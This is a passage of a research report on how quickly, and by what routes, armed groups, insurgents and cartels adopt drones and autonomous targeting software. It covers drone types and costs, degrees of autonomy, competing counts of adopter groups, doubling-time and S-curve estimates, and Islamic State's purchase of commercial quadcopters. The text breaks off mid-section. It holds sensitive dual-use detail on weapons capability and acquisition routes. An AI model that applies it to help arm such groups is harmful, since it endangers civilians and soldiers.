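# How Fast and by What Routes Non-State Armed Groups Adopt Drones and Autonomous Weapons

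## Armed groups, drones and degrees of autonomy

A non-state armed group is an organised group that uses weapons and does not belong to any state's forces. The term includes insurgents, terrorist groups, militias, drug cartels and gangs. Since about 2014, many of them have adapted small civilian drones (aircraft with no pilot on board) for scouting and attack, and a few have larger drones that can strike targets in other countries. Over the same period, armies have begun to use software for part of the drone pilot's work, such as steering the last stretch of a flight, picking out vehicles in video or choosing what to strike. Armed groups have obvious reasons to want that software too, and the record of how they adopted drones is the best evidence of how soon they will have it.

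In that record, how long after a technology becomes available do these groups start to use it, by what routes does it reach them, and what slows them down?

### Who the groups are

Published definitions of a non-state armed group differ, which affects any count of them. The *Global Report on the Acquisition, Weaponization and Deployment of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (UN Office of Counter-Terrorism and Conflict Armament Research, 2024) uses the widest, which covers any unauthorised group that acquires, arms or flies drones, whatever its motive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which negotiates with armed groups to reach the people living under them, uses the term only for groups that are legally parties to an armed conflict. *ICRC engagement with armed groups in 2025* (Bamber-Zryd, 2025) counted more than 380 armed groups of concern to the ICRC, of which a little over 130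 were parties to a conflict.

GISF's *How drones are reshaping humanitarian space* (2026), a paper for aid organisations, treats organised crime as a separate kind of drone user. For a study of how technology spreads, a wide definition of "non-state armed group" that includes criminal groups works best, because a cartel and an insurgent army can buy the same drone from the same shop. The definition still excludes firms under contract to a government, because they act for a state. One example is a private company that, according to GISF, carried out 141 armed drone strikes for the Haitian government between March 2025 and January 2026.

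Insurgents fight to replace a government or break away from it. They usually need land and people, which they tax to fund the war, and they seek help from foreign states. The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen and have Iranian backing, are the standard example. Terrorist groups, in the narrow sense, attack civilians to frighten a wider audience. They can do this with little money and no territory, and may value film of an attack as much as the damage. Militias defend a community, a faction or a patron, often beside the state's army, and tend to get their money from whomever they protect. Cartels seek profit, and hold territory along smuggling routes and in towns they extort.

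Armed groups can fit more than one of these types. Islamic State governed cities and raised taxes while it organised terrorist attacks abroad. In February 2025 the United States designated six Mexican cartels as terrorist organisations, according to El Faro's *Mexican Cartels Export Ukraine's Drone Warfare to Guatemala*, but the designation itself did not change their income or aims. Bamber-Zryd found that 102 armed groups, about a quarter of the total, are on the terrorist list of the state where they operate. A group's income, territory and aims are better guides to how it will use drones than a government's decision to list it as terrorist.

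A group that holds land has somewhere to train pilots and run a workshop. In the ICRC survey, 92 groups fully control territory and another 138 contest it, and about four in five of these have done so for four years or more. Half of all groups levy taxes. In the Americas, 2 million people live under a group's full control and 33 million in areas that a group contests, compared with 43 million and 68 million in Africa. This is roughly what one would expect in the Americas, where many groups live off illegal trade and have little wish to govern. The figures come from what ICRC staff see in the field, and the ICRC does not present them as a complete census.

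How much precision a group needs depends on its aims. GISF argues that intimidation and persistence often matter more to criminal groups than killing. Brookings' *How Mexican cartels are using drones, now and in the future* (2026) reports that the Jalisco New Generation Cartel drove out tens of thousands of people by bombing rural parts of Michoacán from drones. A group that wants to empty a district doesn't need software that can find a specific target. It might still want such software for assassinations, which Brookings expects to spread.

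### Three kinds of drone

*Moving Targets*, a study from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, sorts the drones that matter for terrorism into consumer quadcopters, first-person-view (FPV) drones and long-range one-way attack drones.

A commercial drone is a small aircraft for filming, hobby flying or farming. Most have four rotors, hover by themselves and take very little training to fly. The model that established the market in 2013 cost $629, flew for 15 minutes and had a control range of 300 metres. Its 2025 successor flies for 51 minutes, works at more than 20 miles and costs under $2,500. Armed groups use these drones mainly as cameras, to locate soldiers, film propaganda and help mortar crews correct their fire. The drones can also drop small munitions. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, rank surveillance as the most common use among armed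 groups, as do the states that answered a questionnaire from UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research.

The pilot of an FPV drone sees through its camera, usually with goggles, and often flies it straight into the target. These drones began as racing machines. They are fast and cheap, typically under $500, and they lack the electronics that make a camera drone easy to fly. In Ukraine they have become the main anti-tank weapon, with a reach of about 20 km. Sources disagree about how hard they are to fly. The ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones says people with no flight training can do it, while *Moving Targets* rates them as more demanding than camera drones in resources and skill. The disagreement may be partly about the target, since a parked lorry is easier to hit than a moving one.

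A long-range one-way attack drone resembles a slow, cheap cruise missile. The best known, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, flies at about 120 mph, costs perhaps $35,000 and has a claimed range of 2,500 km; in some cases it has flown more than 1,200 km. Groups use these drones to strike targets that are typically large and fixed, such as an airport or an oil depot in another country. *Moving Targets* predicts that this threat will come mainly from large organisations with access to Iranian technology: Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis.

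Most armed groups still do not use armed drones. In Bamber-Zryd's survey, 12% of armed groups used aerial weapons such as drones, while around 90% used infantry weapons and explosives. The survey covered weapons, so the 12% probably excludes groups that use drones only for scouting. More than 90% of non-state drone attacks take place in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025).

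### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy is the share of a weapon's work done without a person. Writers use the word for very different degrees of independence, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says they routinely confuse even the official terms. For any drone, it helps to ask whether a person steers it and whether a person chose the target.

In remote piloting, a person does both. An FPV pilot chasing a truck steers until impact. The drone depends on its radio link, so jamming (radio interference that cuts a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation) can bring it down or send it astray. A hill that blocks the signal can do the same.

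Pre-programmed flight requires neither a pilot nor AI. A person picks a point on the map before launch and an autopilot flies the drone there, as when a Shahed is sent to hit a power station. Interference with satellite navigation can still throw the drone off course. The drone also cannot detect its target, so if the target has driven away, it hits the empty location.

Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight to a target a person has chosen. It is attractive because jamming in the final seconds no longer saves the target. When Ukraine attacked Russian airbases with small drones in June 2025, pilots flew them remotely, and in some cases software completed the run to the aircraft. US rules class such weapons, like "fire and forget" missiles, as semi-autonomous because they attack only targets an operator has selected (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates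 guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

Target recognition software detects and classifies possible targets in camera or other sensor data. It may draw a box around something that looks like a tank, but the pilot decides whether to attack. With target selection, the software makes that decision too. Some warships already carry defences that detect and engage incoming missiles by themselves, an example the ICRC uses, though these work in controlled surroundings against an object that is hard to mistake. Under the US definition, which DefenseScoop quotes, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator".

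Coordinated drones share what they detect and divide the work among themselves, without a person assigning it. If one of ten drones finds a convoy, for example, the others turn towards it and each targets a different vehicle. Ten drones guided by separate pilots or programmed routes are not coordinated in this sense, although news reports tend to call both cases swarms. The UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research study lists a 2018 attack on a military base by the Syrian group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham as a rudimentary "swarm", with the word in quotation marks. Swarm attacks were among the uses that states reported least.

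A single drone can combine several of these. It might fly a programmed route, search for targets with recognition software and make its final approach under terminal guidance. The phrase "autonomous targeting software" is therefore clear only if the writer says which part of finding, selecting and striking a target the software handles.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a drone as fully autonomous only if it can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. CSIS judges that nobody, including states, has fielded such a drone, and that Russia has come closest. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard describes existing systems as having "task-level autonomy", such as tracking, assisted navigation and terminal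 guidance. *Moving Targets* goes further and reports that some makers already produce systems that find, select and engage targets with no person involved. These accounts can all be true, because a product may not yet be in regular use as a weapon, and a drone can select its own targets and still fall short of the CSIS standard.

### AI that does not steer a weapon

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis alongside autonomous weapons. Decision-support systems help staff plan attacks, pick targets and judge the results, work that the ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes as "upstream of the use of force".

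Armed groups use AI in simpler ways, such as having a chatbot draft a plan, translate a manual or write propaganda. Anyone with a phone can do this on the day the chatbot is released. Counting it as adoption of military AI would give a delay of nearly zero, but would not show how soon the same group could field a drone that picks its own targets, which requires aircraft, cameras, processors and people who can make them work together. A chatbot that teaches a fighter about drones should be counted among the routes by which skills spread.

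### The delay and the routes

Adoption means that a group takes up a technology, and the analyst has to decide whether to count it from first use, first attack or routine use. The adoption lag is the time from when the technology becomes widely available, or when states begin using it on a large scale, to the group's first use.

The measured adoption lag depends heavily on which dates are chosen. Chávez and Swed estimate that commercial drones became accessible to a broad range of armed groups in about 2013. Islamic State was using small drones in Iraq from about 2014, a lag of roughly a year. According to Brookings, Mexican cartels were scouting with drones by early 2016 at the latest and attacking with them by 2020 at the latest, so their lag is up to three years for scouting and up to seven for attacks. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran supports, sent drones carrying explosives into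 Israel in 2006, years before the consumer market took off, so its lag has to be measured from when states began using drones.

Drones and skills arrive by four routes:

- Purchase: the group, or someone acting for it, buys drones or parts on the civilian market.
- State supply: a government provides drones, parts or training.
- Learning from others: fighters pick up skills from allied groups, foreign veterans or the internet.
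- Own manufacture: the group builds drones itself or substantially modifies the ones it has.

Of the 21 states that answered the UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research questionnaire, 14 reported purchase, 10 manufacture or modification and 8 state supply, and a third had seen groups cooperate to get drones. Eleven reported smuggling, which moves goods that someone has already bought, made or supplied. Theft and battlefield capture came last. The average state reported 2.6 of these methods, which indicates that groups mix them. This finding deserves more weight than the ranking, because the sample is small and voluntary, nobody verified the answers, and attempts count alongside successes.

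### Why drones are the nearest precedent

Targeting software resembles earlier drones in that civilian industry makes the ingredients and states at war show what they can do. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reports that Ukraine started from publicly available AI models. The likely users are also the same groups, and because the software needs a drone to run on, a group that has never flown one would first have to learn how. UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research compare the spread of drone skills with the spread of bomb-making skills. The comparison is fair for the know-how but not for the product, because consumer industry releases better drones each year and has never done this for bombs.

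Software differs from drones mainly in that it costs almost nothing to copy. Each drone goes to one owner, and a one-way attack destroys it. Border officials can also find drones or their parts. A representative of Yemen's government, for example, described a seizure of 100 engines in January 2023, which he linked to Houthi smuggling. A group can copy one program to every suitable drone it owns and share it with all its allies without sending anything through customs. *Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a primer from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, says of open-source technology in general that nobody controls who obtains it. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how Ukrainian firms are developing standalone programs for recognition, navigation and the final approach that work across different types of aircraft.

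It is unclear how much this shortens the delay. The program still needs an onboard camera and processor, and *Moving Targets* puts the extra cost of lock-on guidance at a few hundred dollars a drone, a large addition to an aircraft that costs under $500. Ukraine's developers also trained their models on classified battlefield data, which armed groups do not have. But the data are needed only for training, so anyone who obtains a copy of the finished model needs neither the data nor the people who gathered them.

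## Counting adopters and calculating how fast they grow

Published counts of the armed groups that have drones, or have attacked with them, range from 20 to 565, mostly because the counters chose to include different things. An analyst who wants to use the spread of drones as a guide to the spread of targeting software needs a growth rate, and that rate depends on which count is used.

### What makes a group an adopter

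An adopter could be a group that owns a drone, has flown one, has attacked with one, or attacks with them regularly. Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which fights around Lake Chad, reached these stages years apart. The national security publication Lawfare dates the earliest reports of its scouting with drones to 2020, its experiments with armed drones to 2022 or 2023, and its first armed drone attack to December 2024. Counting from 2013, when accessible commercial drones arrived, ISWAP's adoption lag was seven years to first reported use and eleven years to first attack.

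Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) may not have reached routine drone use. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP, ten of them attacks and the rest scouting flights, from the records of Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), which logs political violence worldwide. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, had more than 100 cases of drone violence in three years, or about three a month. A rule requiring one attack a month over a year would probably include JNIM and exclude ISWAP. None of the main global counts uses such a rule, although a commander deciding what defences to buy would care more about regular attackers than about groups that struck once.

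Possession is the least demanding test of adoption and the hardest to observe, because a group that has not yet flown its drones leaves little evidence. *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes a raid in late 2002 in which Colombian troops found nine model aircraft in two camps of the FARC guerrillas. The government alleged that the guerrillas planned to load them with explosives and fly them into an oilfield. If a model aircraft counts as a drone, the FARC was an adopter in 2002 when adoption is defined by possession, but not when it is defined by first attack.

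Most datasets count a group as an adopter from its first drone attack, because explosions get reported. They therefore miss groups that use drones only for scouting, and few of the states that UNOCT and Conflict Armament Research consulted had seen a group succeed in arming a drone.

The threshold for counting a group as an adopter affects the growth rate as well as the total. Mexican cartels and ISWAP each began scouting with drones about four years before attacking with them. Groups like these enter a count of attackers long after they started flying drones, so part of any surge in that count comes from groups that already had them. If newer groups move from scouting to attacking more quickly, the number of attackers will grow faster than the number of drone users.

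### Groups, events or countries

The *Global Peace Index 2026*, from the Sydney think tank Institute for Economics & Peace, reports that recorded drone strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to over 42,000 in 2025, doubling about every 12 months. But roughly four in five of the strikes since 2018 took place in the war between Russia and Ukraine, so the growth mostly reflects drone use by two state armies.

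Drone attacks by armed groups can multiply even when few new groups start using drones. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes, reports nearly 60 drone attacks in Africa in 2025, almost triple the number from the year before. JNIM and the Azawad Liberation Front, another group based in Mali, carried out more than half of them.

Whether a study counts attacks or groups also changes which regions stand out. The Middle East and North Africa dominate Horsey and colleagues' count of attacks, but a list of groups gives far more weight to Myanmar, where many small rebel forces fly cheap drones against the army.

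Counting countries is cruder still, since a country with one drone-using militia counts the same as a country with fifty. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) finds that non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries in 2025. Country counts are hard to get wrong, because investigators often cannot tell which of several militias launched a drone but nearly always know which country it landed in.

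### What the global counts include

*Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Callamard, 2020), a report by the UN's expert on unlawful killings, gives the lowest global figure. It counts at least 20 groups that had reportedly obtained drones, armed or unarmed, whether or not they had used them. The count relies mainly on lists that two research organisations, New America and Project Ploughshares, compiled from public reports. The named examples include the Houthis, "Venezuelan military defectors", who may not be an organised group, and the Libyan National Army, which carried out more than 600 drone strikes.

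In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption*, Chávez and Swed count 65 adopters, defining adoption as any use of drones, including propaganda and scouting. They built a dataset of 998 armed groups between 1995 and 2019 to study which ones adopted drones. If all 65 are in that dataset, about one group in fifteen had adopted drones by the end of 2019. The data come from open sources, as Swed (2019) explains in *Violent Non-State Actors Usage of Drone Technology*, so a group that kept its drone use secret would not be counted.

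The best-known growth figure comes from the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2024*. The number of non-state groups that carried out at least one drone attack rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023. This is a yearly count, so a group that attacked in 2021 and then stopped is not in the 2023 figure. Over the same years, the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40.

In December 2025, ACLED reported that 469 non-state groups had attacked with drones at least once in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Its list covers insurgents, militias, gangs and transnational cartels. The 2026 peace index gave the highest figure, 565 armed groups with at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025.

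| Source | Count | Threshold | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callamard | at least 20 | reported possession, armed or unarmed | up to mid-2020 |
| Chávez and Swed | 65 | any use | dataset covers 1995–2019 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, 2024 edition | 6, rising to 91 | an attack in that year | 2018 to 2023 |
| ACLED | 469 | an attack at any time in the period | five years to 2025 |
| Institute for Economics & Peace, 2026 edition | 565 | an attack at any time in the period | 2018 to 2025 |

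Chávez and Swed's count of 65 and the institute's count of six refer to almost the same moment, but they are less contradictory than they look because the 65 includes every kind of use over 25 years, while the six includes only groups that attacked in 2018.

ACLED's count is harder to reconcile with the ICRC's. The 12% of groups with aerial weapons in Bamber-Zryd's survey come to about 46, a tenth of the number of drone attackers ACLED counts. ACLED's drone attackers also outnumber all the groups on the ICRC's list, which has just over 380. The two organisations must define a group differently. The ICRC lists groups that matter to its humanitarian work, while an event database such as ACLED can give a separate entry to every named gang and village militia that someone reports.

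The 469 and the 565 both come from ACLED's data, so the difference between them also needs explaining. The longer period behind the 565 would add groups that attacked only in the early years, but there cannot have been many of those, because the institute's own series has just six attackers in 2018. The larger figure may include state forces. Vision of Humanity's *Record conflicts drive peace to historic low as AI warfare surges*, a release on the institute's website, presents the 565 as evidence of spread "beyond nation-states". Vision of Humanity's *Behind the evolution to a less peaceful world* describes the same groups as "including non-state actors", which would be an odd phrase if they were all non-state. The institute says that the number of states with a recorded strike more than tripled between 2018 and 2025. If it started from 16, there were about 50 by the end, enough to account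 for about half the gap. Until the institute clarifies this, 469 is the safer number for non-state groups.

The figures of 91, 469 and 565 are all based on ACLED's records, so they don't independently confirm that numbers have risen steeply. Other datasets can't confirm it either, because they exclude most armed groups by design. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, tracks only transfers of military-grade drones, so its list would have missed the cheap drones that Islamic State sent on hundreds of sorties, according to Chávez and Swed (2020). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's *UCDP Drones in GED* (2022) covers 2001 to 2021 and includes only events from armed conflicts or campaigns against civilians that are already in the programme's records.

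### From counts to doubling times

A doubling time turns two counts into a rate that an analyst can compare with others:

doubling time = period × log 2 ÷ log (later count ÷ earlier count)

The number of attacking groups grew from six to 91 in 60 months, a factor of 15.2. Dividing the logarithm of 15.2 (1.18) by the logarithm of 2 (0.30) gives about 3.9 doublings, or one about every 15 months. The number of states grew from 16 to 40, which by the same formula is a doubling about every 45 months.

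ACLED's figures give a very different result. Of its 469 groups, 58 were newcomers and 411 had started earlier, so the total grew 14% in a year. At that rate, it takes more than five years to double. Other figures in ACLED's review cover only the first 11 months of 2025. If the count of newcomers does too, a full year would bring about 63, and the doubling time would be just under five years.

The same data therefore yield estimates of both 15 months and five years, partly because the formula is very sensitive to a small starting number. If there had really been 12 attackers in 2018, with six unrecorded, the doubling time would be about 20 months. With 20 attackers it would be 27 months, so missing 14 of the hundreds of groups in the world would nearly double the estimate. The same error in the 2023 count would matter much less, since 14 extra groups that year would shorten the doubling time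 by less than a month.

The two results also measure different populations. The institute counts groups active in a given year, while ACLED's total is cumulative over five years, so it cannot show groups giving up drones. It also gives a militia that dropped one grenade in 2021 and then disbanded the same weight as JNIM. The yearly count can fall, which makes it a better measure of the present threat, but it also fluctuates with ceasefires and offensives that have nothing to do with technology. The yearly chart in the institute's 2026 edition has an axis marked only up to 200, so the number of groups that attacked in any single year must be far below 565.

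### Testing the word "exponentially"

ACLED writes that the number of groups attacking with drones "has increased exponentially since 2020". This is correct in the everyday sense of "a lot". Strictly, exponential growth is an increase of the same percentage each year, so each year must bring more new groups than the last.

The 2025 figure does not meet that test. If all 411 earlier groups made their first attacks in the previous four years, an average of about 103 groups started each year, and the 58 newcomers in 2025 are little more than half that. Some of the 411 will have started before the five-year period and continued into it. But for 58 to equal the earlier average, at least 179 of the 411 would have to have started before the period, and the institute's series begins with only six attackers in 2018.

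Late reports will add some groups to the 2025 list, but they would have to add a great many to restore exponential growth. The rise from six to 91 groups implies growth of 72% a year, and at that rate a base of 411 would have gained almost 300 in a year.

The figures for earlier years are also uncertain. If the number of groups attacking each year rose smoothly from six to 91, the six yearly counts would add up to about 210. The total number of groups by the end of 2023 could be no higher than that, because any group that attacked in more than one year would be counted more than once. For the total to reach 411, roughly 200 more groups would have had to start in 2024 alone. Either there was an enormous wave of new users in 2024, followed by a sharp drop, or ACLED has since added groups to earlier years that were not in its records when the institute made its 2024 count. The second explanation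 seems more likely, and if it is right, a trend calculated from the 91 to the 469 would be misleading.

ACLED could resolve this by publishing the number of groups that made their first drone attack each year, using a single definition of a group. Exponential growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The available figures suggest that the line rose steeply at first and has begun to flatten.

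### The S-curve and its ceiling

Theories of diffusion predict that bend. In these theories, adoption of a new technology starts slowly, speeds up as people copy one another, and finally slows because few non-adopters are left. Plotted over time, the total number of adopters forms an S-shaped curve. Chávez and Swed describe something like the first half of that curve, with a few high-capacity groups adopting drones before the surge that began around 2013.

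In the simplest version of the model, this year's growth equals the early growth rate multiplied by the share of the population that has not yet adopted:

growth this year = early growth × (1 − adopters ÷ ceiling)

The ceiling is the number of groups that will ever adopt. Adoption is fastest when half of those groups have joined. While adopters are few, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve looks nearly exponential, so the early years don't show where the ceiling is, and extending the early rate will overshoot. Doubling every 15 months from 91 groups in 2023 would produce about 4,000 groups by 2030, four times as many as Chávez and Swed found in a quarter of a century.

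If early growth was 72% a year and growth in 2025 was 14% on a base of 411 groups, the formula puts the ceiling at about 510 groups. If early growth was 36% a year, the ceiling is about 675, and at 20% it is about 1,400. These figures are only illustrative because they combine two incompatible series. They show that the 2025 slowdown could mean that drone use among armed groups is nearly saturated or less than a third complete, depending on an early growth rate that nobody knows well.

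A better way to find the ceiling is to count the candidates. ACLED's total would need to be compared with the number of all non-state groups in its own database, since the ICRC's 380 is too narrow and Chávez and Swed's 998 includes groups that disappeared long ago. Not every candidate will adopt. A neighbourhood gang may have little use for a drone, and Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues thought heavily forested areas suited scouting drones less well than deserts and cities. But Myanmar, which has wooded hills, later became one of the conflicts with the most non-state drone use, so judgements about who will never adopt should be treated with some caution.

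The ceiling rises when drones get cheaper or easier to fly and when a war creates new armed groups. It can fall if peace agreements dissolve them or if defences become good enough that drones are no longer worth using.

### Errors that change the rate

ACLED does not record every attack, but gaps in its coverage distort the doubling time only if the coverage changes. If it recorded half of the attackers in both 2018 and 2023, the ratio between the years, and so the doubling time, would be correct. If coverage improved, growth would look faster than it was. For example, if ACLED recorded a third of the attackers in 2018 and two thirds in 2023, the true numbers would be about 18 and 137, and the doubling time would be 20 months, not the 15 calculated from the recorded figures.

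ACLED's coverage probably did improve. According to its December 2025 review, it reached global coverage six years earlier, after the year of the 2018 count, though its researchers may have filled in some of the gaps since. The review also records more than 185,000 violent events of all kinds in 2025, nearly twice the number in 2021. Some of that increase is more war and some may be better reporting, and both would raise the number of drone users even if each group were no more likely to use drones than before. An analyst can correct for this by using only the countries that ACLED covered throughout and calculating the share of all active groups that used drones each year.

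ACLED also revises its records. The 2024 peace index gave 421 drone strikes for 2018, and the 2026 edition gives 364 for the same year. A 14% revision matters little when strikes have increased a hundredfold, but adding or removing two or three groups from a starting count of six would change the doubling time considerably.

After the coup of February 2021, dozens of long-established ethnic armies and new local defence forces took up arms against Myanmar's military, and the Institute for Economics & Peace calls the country the most prominent case of non-state drone use. Many of these forces share instructions, suppliers and enemies, so counting each one separately treats related decisions to adopt drones as independent. The institute does not say how many of the 91 groups it counted were in Myanmar. If 50 were, leaving them out would lengthen the doubling time from 15 months to about 22.

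New groups also distort the adoption lag. A militia that formed in 2021 and flew a drone in 2022 has a lag of one year, although its members could have bought the same drone in 2013. Measuring from 2013 gives a lag of nine years, which is equally misleading because the group did not exist for the first eight. It is sensible to report both the date the drone became available and the date the group formed, and to calculate the growth rate with and without Myanmar.

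Attribution errors are less common, but they matter for first attacks, where a single event decides whether a group counts as an adopter. On 29 January 2026, gunmen attacked the airport and airbase in Niamey, the capital of Niger. Serwat's *Reported drone use in Niamey airport attack* notes that some accounts had the attackers using drones to deliver explosives, while others mentioned only mortars and rocket-propelled grenades. Islamic State's newsletter credited its Sahel branch. If drones were used, this would be that branch's first armed drone attack in Niger. But a video from another Islamic State outlet shows fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad, which suggests that experienced drone operators from ISWAP may have helped. Depending on how a coder reads this evidence, the attack could be recorded as a new adopter's first drone attack, another by an existing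 adopter, or not a drone attack.

Event totals have the same uncertainty on a larger scale. For example, The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two counts of drone attacks in Colombia in 2025, 149 from ACLED and 333 from the defence ministry.

### Bursts and stages

An S-curve describes how one technology spreads through one population, but it does not predict when a new technique will appear. Some terrorism researchers think most change happens at those moments. They borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. On their account, terrorist groups experimented with drones to little effect from the 1990s until 2014. Islamic State then armed commercial drones on a large scale within a few years, and from about 2018 to 2024 most other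 groups copied its methods without improving on them much. The researchers see the war in Ukraine, with its fast FPV drones and AI guidance, as the shock that ends this plateau.

The plateau coincides with the years in which the institute's count of attackers rose fifteenfold. Both can be right, because the punctuated account is about methods and the count is about users. A method can spread without changing, and may spread more easily that way, since a group that copies a settled technique doesn't have to keep learning. But the dates of the plateau are a matter of judgement, and the account excludes the Houthis' long-range drones as an exception. If that exception is big enough, the period looks more like gradual change than a plateau.

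Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues offer a pattern with four stages:

- Early adoption: a group tries a new consumer technology and mostly fails.
- Iteration: companies improve the product for their customers, and the group learns alongside them.
- Breakthrough: the group's success rate rises markedly.
- Competition: companies and governments develop countermeasures, with an uncertain outcome.

They date early adoption of drones to 1994–2005 and iteration to 2005–2014. Their first case is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released sarin on the Tokyo underground. In 1994 it tried to turn a remote-controlled helicopter into a weapon, but the helicopter crashed. The cult had scientists from leading universities and wealth estimated at up to $1.5 billion, so its failure is better explained by the aircraft of the time than by the people flying them. During the iteration stage, police in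 Western countries stopped four terrorist plots that involved unmanned vehicles, one of which, in Ohio, never got past research.

The stages measure how well groups perform, which neither a count of users nor an S-curve can do. They also explain why early failures are little reason for reassurance. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues compare these failures to the rough first version of a product that a company releases to learn from. They add that the pattern does not always hold, since a group's first attempt is sometimes a great success and later ones disappoint.

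They say less about three other weaknesses. Both of their case studies, drones and social media, are technologies that armed groups eventually mastered, and the study would not have included one that groups tried and abandoned. They also don't specify how much the success rate must rise to count as a breakthrough, so a stage is easier to identify afterwards than while it is happening. Finally, their dates apply to armed groups in general. ISWAP started around 2020, when consumer drones were already mature, but still needed about four years to get from scouting to its first armed drone attack.

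Chávez and Swed, the punctuated account and the four-stage model all place the turning point in 2013 or 2014. An analyst counting attackers could not have used any of them to predict that date. About twenty years passed between Aum's crashed helicopter and Islamic State's armed quadcopters, and the count would have stayed close to zero for nearly all of that time.

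## Buying drones on the open market: Islamic State, 2014 to 2018

Islamic State had no government to supply it with drones, so it bought quadcopters from ordinary shops and websites. Between 2014 and 2017, while it governed territory in Iraq and Syria, including Mosul and Raqqa, it went from filming with a camera drone to carrying out dozens of drone bombings a month. It is the best-documented case of a group acquiring drones by purchase, because its opponents captured many of its aircraft and some of the programme's paperwork, and police in several countries arrested people who had allegedly bought for it.

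### From filming to bombing

The first public sign of the programme came in August 2014, when the group released quadcopter footage taken in Syria before a ground assault, according to Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault (2023), in *Étude comparative de l’usage des drones par des groupes armés non étatiques*. They found only scattered sightings in 2015. In March 2016 a drone flew over a US base in Iraq, and a few days later accurate artillery fire killed a US marine. They infer that the drone had located the target.

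*The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) dates the planning of the bombing campaign to at least a year before the first death, because in 2015 fighters were already filling in mission forms that listed "bombing" as an option.

The first killing by a drone device, in October 2016, worked like a booby trap. Kurdish soldiers in Iraq brought down a drone and took it back to their base to inspect it, where a bomb hidden inside killed two of them and wounded others, including two French soldiers. Such a trick soon stops working, but by January 2017 Islamic State had a method it could repeat, dropping small munitions from quadcopters. It released a video with nearly a dozen scenes of these attacks on soldiers and vehicles, edited to show no misses. Hezbollah had reportedly used the same method in Syria in August 2016, but Islamic State used it constantly.

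Rassler estimates that in spring 2017, during the battle for Mosul, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, who then led US special operations forces, described a 24-hour period early that year in which 70 drones flew, 12 of them overhead at once. That day must have been exceptional, because other accounts of the battle put the usual number at 10 to 15 flights a day. In June a soldier near Raqqa told French journalists that he expected 15 or 16 attacks by nightfall. In all of September there were seven reported drone sightings.

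Counting again from 2013, Islamic State took one year to fly its first scouting drones, three to kill with a drone for the first time, and four to bomb routinely. The last step was by far the fastest, as the group went from its first drone killing to its peak rate of attack in about six months, after two years in which outsiders had seen little sign of progress.

### How many attacks

Veilleux-Lepage and Archambault identified 338 reports of drone use by Islamic State between 30 September 2016 and 11 February 2018, of which 262 involved an attack by the drone itself. They built their own dataset because they considered the existing ones, including ACLED's, incomplete. Veilleux-Lepage had earlier found that the Global Terrorism Database, a widely used record of attacks, lacked almost three-quarters of the politically motivated aircraft hijackings between 1931 and 2001.

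Their team searched newspapers in English, French, Arabic, Hebrew and Turkish, along with government websites, academic studies, reports by arms-trafficking monitors and the group's videos and manuals. For each incident they recorded the date, place, type of drone, target, effect and sources, and they compared several sources where they could.

The dataset still counts only what somebody chose to publish, which favours attacks over scouting. The 78% of reports that involve an attack is therefore a poor measure of how the group spent its flying hours. The total of 262 attacks is probably too low as well. At Rassler's rate for spring 2017, the group would have reached that total in three to four and a half months, but the dataset covers more than sixteen. Either the peak was very short or many attacks were never publicly reported.

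Other counts cannot settle this, because they draw on the same material. The New Arab's *Killer toys* describes a database of more than 200 attacks in 2017, compiled from the group's own media. Rassler's monthly estimate rests partly on Motherboard's *The Islamic State Conducted Hundreds of Drone Strikes*, which reports a count made from images and includes a warning that many more missions had gone unseen. The counts are therefore good evidence of the rise and fall but a poor guide to the total.

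### Sixteen sellers in seven countries

Rassler found that Islamic State bought drones and related equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine of the companies, in the United States and Canada, appear in US court records. Conflict Armament Research identified the other seven, in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait, by tracing nine captured drones through their serial numbers. The two samples are small and have no seller in common, which suggests that the full number was a good deal higher.

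The tracing shows how quickly a drone bought at retail could reach the front. One of the nine drones was bought through an Indian website in August 2016 and activated in November, apparently in the United Kingdom. Soon afterward it turned up in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq, and investigators documented it after it was recovered.

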